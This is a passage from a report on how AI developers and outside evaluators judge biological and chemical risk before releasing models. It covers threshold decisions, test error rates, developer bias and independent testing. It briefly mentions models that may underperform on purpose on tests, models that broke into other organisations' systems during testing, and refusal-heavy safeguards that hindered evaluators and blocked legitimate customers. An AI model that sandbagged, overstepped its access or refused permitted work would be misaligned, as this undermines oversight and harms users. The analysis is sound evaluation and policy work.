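The majority rule is harder to defend. OpenAI suspects that designing new pathogens is an important bottleneck, and the three Critical tests measure different parts of design. A model that excelled at one and did poorly on the other two would stay below Critical. This is reasonable if an attacker needs all three skills, but a mistake if one is enough. Skipping the third test also loses information about the trend, since the July score was fairly close to the threshold.

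OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicators for its whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Its verdict on chemical weapons is therefore not supported by any chemical test.

### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards without proof

When Anthropic decided in May 2025 that it couldn't rule out ASL-3 uplift for Claude Opus 4, it had results from many tests, including the acquisition-planning trial, expert red teaming, written virology tasks and short computational biology tasks.

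The planning trial probably influenced the decision most, because it was the only test that compared people with and without the model. A small trial of written plans could not have shown that Opus 4 enabled an attack. But Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the model was below the threshold, and a large gain on a relevant task was enough to undermine that claim.

The policy at the time left the decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who was also the company's chief scientist. Kaplan said publicly that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make a dangerous virus with the model's help.

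Anthropic could be cautious partly because it had been preparing safeguards. In October 2024 it had described four planned layers of ASL-3 protection: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower and more detailed monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding quickly when someone gets around the protections. A company with no such safeguards ready would have had to delay the release or argue that the model was below the threshold.

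Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4, but under the lower standard. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That is true, but a model weaker than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous.

### ChatGPT agent: High as a precaution

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with its own browser and computer. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in the biological and chemical category. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and described the High classification as precautionary.

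OpenAI does not appear to have based this decision on a single score. In April, it had written that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. An agent that can search, read and run software by itself gives a user more help than a chat model with the same knowledge. If the previous model was close to the threshold and the agent was more useful, OpenAI had little basis for claiming that the agent was still safely below it.

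At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI writes in its November 2026 post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by that committee, which leaves open how often this happens.

### Claude Opus 5.5: above one threshold, below the other

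In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, as it had Claude Opus 5 in July. The CB-1 decision needed little new evidence. Anthropic had judged in April that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Treating another strong model as CB-1 meant keeping existing safeguards.

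In its report on its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that they had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic published the report in June, two weeks after it changed the definition of CB-2. The old definition focused on help to expert-backed teams, and would have made this conclusion considerably harder to justify.

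Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1 with several tests run by people and some automated ones. According to the outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. The verdict therefore depends mostly on the judgment of a few experts who worked with the model. This is probably the right kind of evidence for whether a model could replace experts, but it is hard for anyone else to reproduce.

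Anthropic makes these determinations itself. Since April 2026 it has had to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, and the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report.

Some verdicts also depend on earlier ones. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison saves a lot of testing and is a sound argument if the company judged the stronger model correctly, but any mistake in that judgment may carry over to every weaker model it clears this way.

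### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

One successful demonstration can show that a model has an ability. If the model designs a working DNA sequence, nobody has to ask whether the prompt was good enough. To rule the ability out, assessors have to claim that better prompts, better tools, further training or a more patient user would not have revealed it.

When models were weaker, assessors could point to a bottleneck the model could not help with. Now that models pass most of the easier tests, assessors have to use harder tasks that cover only some of the ways a model might help.

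Even so, assessors can usually demonstrate only part of the ability that a threshold describes, such as troubleshooting an experiment. Neither Opus 4 nor ChatGPT agent had been shown to enable an attack, but both companies added safeguards because they could no longer defend the conclusion that their models could not enable one.

In an invented example, assessors estimate before testing that a model has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold. Their test catches 80% of the models that cross it and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 cross the threshold, and the test flags 240 of these and misses 60. It also flags 70 of the 700 others and passes 630.

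Chance that a model crosses the threshold after a pass = 60 ÷ (60 + 630) ≈ 9%

Chance that a model crosses the threshold after a flag = 240 ÷ (240 + 70) ≈ 77%

A 77% chance that a model is dangerous is enough to justify stronger safeguards. A 9% chance is much lower than 30%, but it still means that about one in eleven models that pass is dangerous, and few people would say that rules out the danger. To lower that chance to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch about 98% of dangerous models.

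The answer also depends heavily on the starting assumptions and on how assessors combine several tests. In the last two rows of the table, each of the three tests has the same error rates as the original test, and their errors are independent.

| Assumptions | Chance after a pass | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9% | 77% |
| Test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 22% | 63% |
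| Starting probability of 70% | 34% | 95% |
| Three tests, majority decides | 4% | 93% |
| Three tests, any single flag counts | 0.5% | 61% |

The second row roughly shows the effect of poor elicitation. The test misses a larger share of dangerous models, so a pass is less reassuring. The third row is closer to the case of a developer whose last model was only just below a threshold. A pass from the same test then leaves a one in three chance that the new model is above the threshold.

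The last two rows show that a majority rule like OpenAI's produces fewer false alarms than a rule that acts on any single flag, but is much worse at ruling danger out. The choice between them should depend on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. The choice made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was below the level on both Critical tests, but it could for a model with uneven abilities. Using several tests also helps less in practice, because the tests share weaknesses. A model that performs badly in one harness or holds back on purpose may do so on all of them.

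Nobody knows the true error rates of any CBRN test. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, evaluators would need a set of models known to be dangerous, and only an attack would prove that conclusively. The probability that a model is dangerous, as estimated before testing, is also a matter of judgement. Developers can't decide whether to release a model by calculation alone, but they could at least state their initial estimate and how much the test results changed it.

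### Whether system cards explain the verdict

In 2025 critics complained that developers published strong scores and then declared their models acceptable without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on most of its four biology tests, yet the company placed it below the High threshold and didn't explain what result would have put it above. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests on Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which results had been decisive. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks, based on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison.

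Eight researchers, some from the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio, proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)* partly to deal with this problem. It is a checklist of 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It resembles the checklists medical researchers use to report clinical trials. Some criteria cover basic facts, such as the number of questions and the exact version of the model. Others cover which results would rule a capability in or out, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. A developer that can't safely publish a detail can show it to an independent body and include its confirmation in the report.

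STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could describe a useless test perfectly and score well.

Three of the researchers then applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most tests, two of them graded the report independently before the group settled disagreements, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The checklist was the researchers' own and didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports, so a low mark means that information was missing, not that a company broke a promise.

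No report did well throughout. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. But each of 16 of the 23 criteria used in the overall comparison was at least partly met by at least one company, so companies could make much of the improvement just by copying one another. No company met the other seven. None gave an example question or a full account of its elicitation, and none specified what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

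Missing details can change what a reader concludes. In the o3 report, OpenAI wrote that both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress, but it had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. In the harder format that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the missing detail was the human experts' score. Once the researchers added it, the model had outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

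OpenAI's 2026 reporting addresses much of the criticism. The August report on GPT-5.6 uses SecureBio's preferred format for the virology test, gives expert baselines for the High tests, and states the warning levels and the rule for combining them. A reader can work out that results above the warning level on two of the three tests would have changed the Critical verdict. Under the same rule, o3 might well have counted as High in April 2025, three months before OpenAI first applied that label to a product.

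The weak point is now the link between the warning levels and the threshold. Models that score above 31% on virology questions outperform most virologists on these questions, but such models gave novices little measurable help in the 2025 laboratory trial. The High verdict may therefore be overcautious. For Critical, OpenAI relied on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists, and no comparable trial exists to check their judgments.

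In Anthropic's reports, by contrast, the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low came to involve more judgement, because Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of the company's concrete tests. The commentator TheZvi had already argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not get the right answer on Opus 5. He was writing about the most serious risks in general, not only biological ones.

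Anthropic has been fairly open about this difficulty, and admitting that a judgement is unclear is better than just announcing "below threshold". But an overall judgement is harder to check than a published warning level, because readers can't tell which result would have reversed it. For CB-2, the company could fix this without giving up expert judgement by publishing, before the tests begin, what the experts would have to observe for it to conclude that the model can replace a leading specialist.

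## How a developer's interests can bias its own assessment

A developer's staff may deliberately hide a result they know is alarming, or describe it in a misleading way. But the developer's interests can affect release verdicts even if everyone involved is honest, because the verdicts depend so heavily on judgement. In motivated judgement, people who hope for a particular answer tend to check unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence. An assessor who sees an alarming score may look for a mistake in the test, which is good practice, but may not do so when the score is reassuring.

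Motivated judgement is probably the more common problem, and it is harder to detect. Investigators may find a suppressed result in a company's records, whereas motivated judgement leaves only a series of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using outside assessors, so at least one developer accepts that the risk is real. Readers of a system card can rarely tell whether either problem has occurred. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information seldom reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

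### The choices a developer controls

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a developer has a conflict of interest in designing tests, running them and interpreting the results.

Staff can settle much of the outcome before anyone runs a test. The model will look safer if their threat scenario involves a lone novice with a small budget and a few weeks than if it involves a patient, well-funded team. Both attackers are plausible, and staff who have already used the model may have a fair idea which one it would help. The wording of the threshold matters just as much. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold shortly before its verdict on Mythos 5. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't easily trust a threshold that changes just as a model approaches it. Staff can also choose tests on which the model does badly, or a trial so small that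 it will rarely find a significant difference.

The most important choice during testing is how much effort to put into elicitation. Elicitation takes staff time and computing power, so a developer can always give a respectable reason for doing less of it. Someone also has to decide when to stop and how strictly to grade. A grader who demands a complete, error-free plan will record less uplift than one who gives credit for getting past a single bottleneck, even if neither knows which participants had access to the model.

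There is even more room for bias in interpreting the results, because every test differs from a real attack in some way. An assessor can dismiss a high score because the test was unrealistic, yet accept a low score on the same test as evidence of safety. The developer also decides which results to publish and in how much detail. A system card that contains only true statements can still mislead readers if it omits a test that went badly.

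### How the same verdict can mean different things

In the earlier invented example, 30% of models were dangerous. The test caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, so about 9% of the models that passed were dangerous.

Now suppose the release date is close. The team uses its standard prompts and skips further training, and the test catches only 50% of dangerous models. If 300 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test misses 150 of them instead of 60. It still passes 630 of the other 700.

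Chance that a model is dangerous after a pass = 150 ÷ (150 + 630) ≈ 19%

The risk after a pass has more than doubled, but the developer can still publish the same statement, that the model did not reach the threshold. It can also do so more often, since 780 of the 1,000 models now pass instead of 690.

Stopping rules can introduce a similar bias. Suppose the team accepts every pass but reruns the test once after every flag, in case the first run went wrong. If the two runs are independent, a dangerous model has two chances to pass.

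| Procedure | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20% | 9% |
| Original test, one rerun after a flag | 36% | 13% |
| Weaker elicitation | 50% | 19% |
| Weaker elicitation, one rerun after a flag | 75% | 25% |

In the last row, two decisions that sound ordinary raise the risk from about one in eleven to one in four. Readers could notice this only if the developer reported its elicitation effort and every rerun. None of the three 2025 system cards that researchers checked against STREAM fully described elicitation.

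### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better data on assessor bias, because drug companies and independent researchers often study the same products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Its main measure is the risk ratio. If half of the other studies found a product effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did.

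| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks of study quality could not explain the bias. Sponsors can also influence a study through other choices, which an AI developer makes too. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors'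 products* (2017) lists several: framing the question, designing and conducting the study, analysing the data, reporting selectively and putting "spin" on the conclusions.

The ratios don't prove that sponsorship caused the difference, since a company may pay for trials of drugs it has good reason to think work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

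Most of this effect came from publication bias, because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths to favour their drugs, though she could examine only the features the trials reported. She did find that companies tended to choose weaker drugs for comparison. An AI developer has a similar opportunity when it chooses the baseline for an uplift study.

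More recent trials have been more open about their methods but have not made their data much more available. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials, of which 409 had some industry funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 89% of these 409, and in 92% of the 303 funded by industry alone. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so the figures for all trials may be lower. Trials funded by industry alone were more likely than the rest to share a full protocol (92% against 72%), but only one of them had made its data available to others. A detailed account of the method, which is mostly what AI developers are asked for under STREAM, is therefore not enough for outsiders to check the result.

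The comparison with AI is useful mainly because it shows that competent studies by apparently honest people can favour whoever pays for them. But CBRN tests measure harm, the outcome on which Cochrane has the least evidence, with only four papers and a confidence interval wide enough to include a large bias in either direction.

Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A drug company usually wants its trial to detect an effect, so careless work that obscures a real benefit hurts the company. An AI developer that wants to release a model usually hopes to find nothing, so careless work that misses a dangerous capability helps it. In this respect, bias may be a worse problem in AI testing. Publication bias is probably a smaller problem for developers that publish a system card with every major model, because although they can leave out individual tests, they can't hide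 a whole assessment the way a drug company can hide a trial.

Nobody can yet calculate a sponsorship ratio for AI, because developers and outsiders rarely run the same test under the same conditions. For example, OpenAI and SecureBio both tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, but they used different prompts and standards.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Boeing case is a single failure, so it can't show how often self-assessment goes wrong. But congressional investigators received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, which make it possible to follow individual decisions, unlike the drug data.

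The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check, on its behalf, that the company's designs meet FAA requirements. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

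*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes both concealment and bad judgement. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency about it.

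Boeing's assumption about pilots looks more like motivated judgement. The company expected pilots to cope if MCAS malfunctioned, and federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing kept its assumption. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee counts this as concealment too, although it acknowledges that Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

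People inside Boeing knew about the pressure on these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of avionics testing to save money, and later gave the chief project engineer stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

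The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, a government watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the arrangement did not make the authorised employees independent enough. It also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Reforms have been slow. In a later review of Boeing's production, the same office (2024) reported that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure.

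AI companies share the conditions at Boeing that most encourage motivated judgement. Employees assess their employer's product under deadlines, and outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. But the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, whereas an AI developer generally makes the release decision itself. AI companies also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes, because errors are harder to detect than in aviation. A crash leaves wreckage and flight data that investigators can use to look for a cause. If an AI developer wrongly clears a model, there may be no attack for years, and if one occurs, investigators may never discover that a model contributed to it.

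### What AI developers have done

No comparable investigation has examined a developer's CBRN assessments, and the public evidence points in both directions.

Critics often begin with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy and drop its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This shows that competition can change a company's policy, but not that it has changed a test result. There is also a serious argument for the new position, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival.

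The change may even make honest findings a little easier. A pause is about the most expensive consequence a finding of danger can have, so a policy that requires one gives assessors the strongest reason to avoid that finding. Without the commitment, assessors are under less pressure, but the public is not as well protected if they do find danger.

Release dates are a more direct concern. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four days after SecureBio delivered its final report. The company had already acted on SecureBio's earlier findings, so the work wasn't a formality. But if a problem had taken a month to investigate, the company would have had to delay the release or go ahead before the investigation was finished. Short deadlines also leave less time for elicitation, which could have much the same effect as moving from the first row of the table of procedures to the third.

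However, developers have sometimes taken precautions that went against their immediate commercial interest when the evidence was unclear, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Such precautions can also block legitimate customers, as Fable 5's original biology safeguards did.

Developers also have knowledge that outsiders would struggle to replace. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its staff trained them further to try to make them as dangerous as possible, then measured the result. A company that wanted only reassurance would probably not have chosen this method. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the work rather than repeat it, because few organisations have the necessary computing infrastructure and expertise. It changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers' advice.

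Fear of scandal and lawsuits should make developers careful too, but only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose that delaying a release costs a company $300 million, and that releasing on time adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the company is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is at most $200 million. Releasing on time is therefore cheaper for the company, even if the courts would hold it fully responsible.

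Some recent disclosures are evidence of good faith. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The incidents did not involve CBRN weapons, but they bear on whether companies will publish bad news. Anthropic's disclosure is the stronger evidence, because nobody had noticed its incidents when they happened, while Hugging Face had noticed the attack by OpenAI's models. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, give both companies credit but argue that the public still cannot know what has not been disclosed. They are campaigning for licensed outside verifiers, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it seems right. Anthropic found its incidents only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that a company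 can be willing to disclose a problem and still not look for it.

### Whether developers overstate the danger

Some critics suspect the opposite bias, that developers overstate the danger. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, and public alarm could lead to regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. The test design choices that can make a model look safe can also make it look dangerous, for example if the developer assumes an unusually capable attacker, uses a weak baseline or grades answers generously.

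The disappointing results of the 2025 laboratory trial give this charge some support. But Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed only that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices serious help. The companies didn't invent the impressive scores either, since many of them come from SecureBio's own testing. And a company that wanted only publicity could make alarming statements without blocking paying customers' requests.

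The two biases could also operate together. A finding that a model has reached the lower threshold is good publicity and adds fairly little expense now that the safeguards exist. Reaching the higher threshold would be much more expensive. A company that followed its interests would therefore tend to report that its models had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported this for their leading models' biological capabilities. But honest assessors would report the same thing if the models were between the two thresholds, as they may well be, so we can't tell from this pattern whether there is any bias.

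### Remedies inside the company

Fixing thresholds in advance has the best evidence behind it. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered beforehand, and Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect after that date. Other research norms changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

An AI developer could register in advance its tests, its elicitation budget, its rule for reruns and the results that would reverse its verdict. The registration would have to be public, or at least held by someone outside the company, because a company can quietly amend an internal document. A reasonable rule for correcting bad thresholds would let the company tighten them at any time, but loosen them only with a published explanation and only for models it has not yet begun to test. Registration wouldn't make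 a weak test stronger. Amazon set its rule in advance, but the rule could still have missed real uplift.

Boeing's authorised employees had a formal duty to represent the FAA, but many still felt pressure from their employer, so giving assessors a separate title isn't enough. They need a manager who isn't responsible for the release, and preferably direct access to the board. Their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on launch dates. These changes are cheap to make, but assessors who own shares in the company will still gain when its products succeed.

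An internal review board can ask why a team stopped testing or ignored a high score. This helps counter motivated judgement because the reviewers haven't spent months hoping for a launch. But senior managers can overrule the board, as they can at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. This can happen even at a regulator. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Developers could make overruling harder by publishing how often it happens and recording the reasons, with hazardous details removed.

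Developers should use blind grading wherever they can, since it prevents graders from favouring one group of participants. But the evidence from drug studies suggests that its benefits are limited. Sponsored studies were better blinded than others and still produced more favourable results. Graders who don't know which plans had a model's help can't correct a bad scenario, a weak baseline or a decision to leave the trial out of the system card.

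The other remedies depend to some extent on protecting staff who report concerns, because employees are usually the only people who know that a team cut its elicitation short or dropped a test. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that nobody had listened to Boeing engineers with specialist knowledge during certification, a problem that protection from dismissal wouldn't have solved. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as a reason why people don't report safety issues, but 49% believed that nobody would address the concerns anyway.

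A useful policy would protect staff who raise concerns, guarantee them a written answer, and let them take an unresolved concern to the board or to a government body that can handle hazardous information. Boeing surveyed its assessors anonymously about pressure, but Congress received the survey only because a whistleblower supplied it. AI developers could run similar surveys and publish the results.

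## How outside evaluators test models before release

Every remedy inside a company leaves its own staff in charge of the assessment, so the usual answer is to bring in outside evaluators. They work under very different arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs: checking the developer's own assessment (confirmation), testing the model with different methods (robustness), and supplying expertise that the developer lacks (supplementation).

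### Three jobs for an outsider

An outsider who checks a developer's work might rerun its tests, review the test design, or read the developer's argument for its release decision based on the results. A rerun can reveal a scoring bug, but it requires nearly the same version of the model and a complete record of the original prompts and scoring rules. The Forum says this is often hard to achieve. A design review can show that a test of pathogen knowledge actually measures general microbiology, but it won't find scoring bugs. Reviewers of the argument can notice when a developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but they see only documents. The outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was mostly a review of the argument.

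An outsider doing independent testing chooses its own methods, as SecureBio did when it tested OpenAI's models. The Forum counts attempts to break a model's safeguards as part of this testing. It also allows the developer's own staff to do the testing if they are sufficiently independent of the main assessment team, which seems optimistic given the experience of Boeing's authorised employees.

Outsiders who supply expertise mostly aren't judging the developer's claims. According to *SecureBio*, a summary of the organisation's part in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, SecureBio helped to develop several automated evaluations that Anthropic used, including long virology tasks built with the firms Deloitte and Signature Science. The same organisation can therefore be an independent evaluator for one developer and a supplier to another.

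A second test can add more if it uses a different method instead of repeating the first. In the earlier invented example, the developer's test caught 80% of dangerous models. It passed 60 dangerous models and 630 harmless ones, so a model that passed had about a 9% chance of being dangerous. If an outsider reruns the same test on the models that passed, and the misses came from the test's design rather than from chance, the rerun will miss the same 60 and the figure will stay at 9%. Now suppose the outsider uses a different test that catches only 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, but makes errors unrelated to those of the first test. It passes 24 of the 60 dangerous models and 567 of the 630 harmless ones, which lowers the figure to about 4%.

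Chance that a model is dangerous after passing both tests = 24 ÷ (24 + 567) ≈ 4%

A weaker test can therefore be the more useful second test. But repeating the developer's test helps a lot if the developer was careless. When elicitation was weak in the example, the chance of danger after a pass was 19%. An outsider who repeated the test with proper elicitation would bring that back down to 9% if the model passed again.

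A contractor who works to the developer's design adds skill but little independence. Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's acquisition trial, but Anthropic designed the trial and decided what to publish about it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not just the evaluator. This includes who defines the harms and the scoring, who controls computing power, funding and access to the model, and whether the evaluators can publish, replicate and continue their work. An organisation can be independent in some of these respects but not others. SecureBio, for example, chooses its methods and publishes its own reports but depends on the developer for access.

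### SecureBio and three OpenAI models

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. It ran its question sets and computer-based tasks, and three of its biologists talked to the model for about 22 hours in total. The biologists had 36 years of laboratory experience between them.

Conversations like these can cover things that a fixed test can't. In one, the model received a set of samples and a research aim and proposed a series of experiments. These largely matched an unpublished study, and the model then correctly interpreted two figures from it. The model is unlikely to have memorised that study, so this is better evidence of reasoning than a high score on a public test, though it is only one example. The biologists also saw the model misread a paper and defend its mistake until someone pointed it out.

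OpenAI had switched off its biological filters for the assessment, but the checkpoints still had their refusal training. SecureBio reported that the model refused so often in the specialist areas of two of the three biologists that they struggled to establish how much it knew. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get past the refusals. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a critical concern.

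For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI largely solved this problem by also supplying the railfree version, which SecureBio's staff used for their conversations. SecureBio judged that the model gave experts "meaningful" uplift on dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, but that a person still had to supply judgement and perspective. This was the impression of a few specialists, with no comparison group. But it concerns expert users, as does OpenAI's Critical threshold, and SecureBio would have struggled to form it using a model that kept refusing.

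The time available then got shorter. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra, soon to be OpenAI's flagship model, before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but got only four business days. According to AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

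Other evaluators have also had little time to test models before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

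Evaluators with three weeks or less can run the tests they already have, but Charnock and colleagues find that they usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. This is a particular problem in biology, where a short assessment is likely to consist mainly of question sets on which leading models already outscore every expert. The work evaluators have to drop, such as custom tasks and long conversations with specialists, would probably reveal more.

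A longer testing period also burdens the developer, which has to provide staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay the release. If the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime, the evaluators may test a version that nobody will use. Developers could avoid some of these problems by giving evaluators early checkpoints to prepare on, then a shorter period with the final version.

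### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, disclosure and the handling of sensitive information. SecureBio, a member of the forum, helped to write it.

Evaluators need enough access to answer the question they are investigating. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 recommends giving them relevant background, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), facts about the training process and data, the developer's own test results and any known vulnerabilities. If customers will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too. When SecureBio applies the standard, it asks for one version as close as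 possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards, and another without filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

To manage conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses its funding and other ties, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and doesn't let developers control its research.

Control of the analysis means that SecureBio chooses its methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds material that could help an attacker. If it removes anything, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. This is useful in CBRN work, where some secrecy is unavoidable, because readers who can't see all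 the evidence still learn whether the published part is enough to support the conclusions.

The disclosure rules require enough detail for readers to interpret the results, including which tests SecureBio ran, with which tools and settings, on which versions of the model and for how long. Because of these rules, the public knows that SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, but the rules didn't get it more time. An evaluator that finds its conditions inadequate can narrow its work, publish a warning or withdraw, which leaves the public with only the developer's assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". AEF-1 makes poor conditions public, which may embarrass a developer into improving them, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to better ones.

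### What SecureBio adds to the standard

SecureBio also follows some rules of its own, mostly to protect its tests. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it never shares with anyone, and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest.

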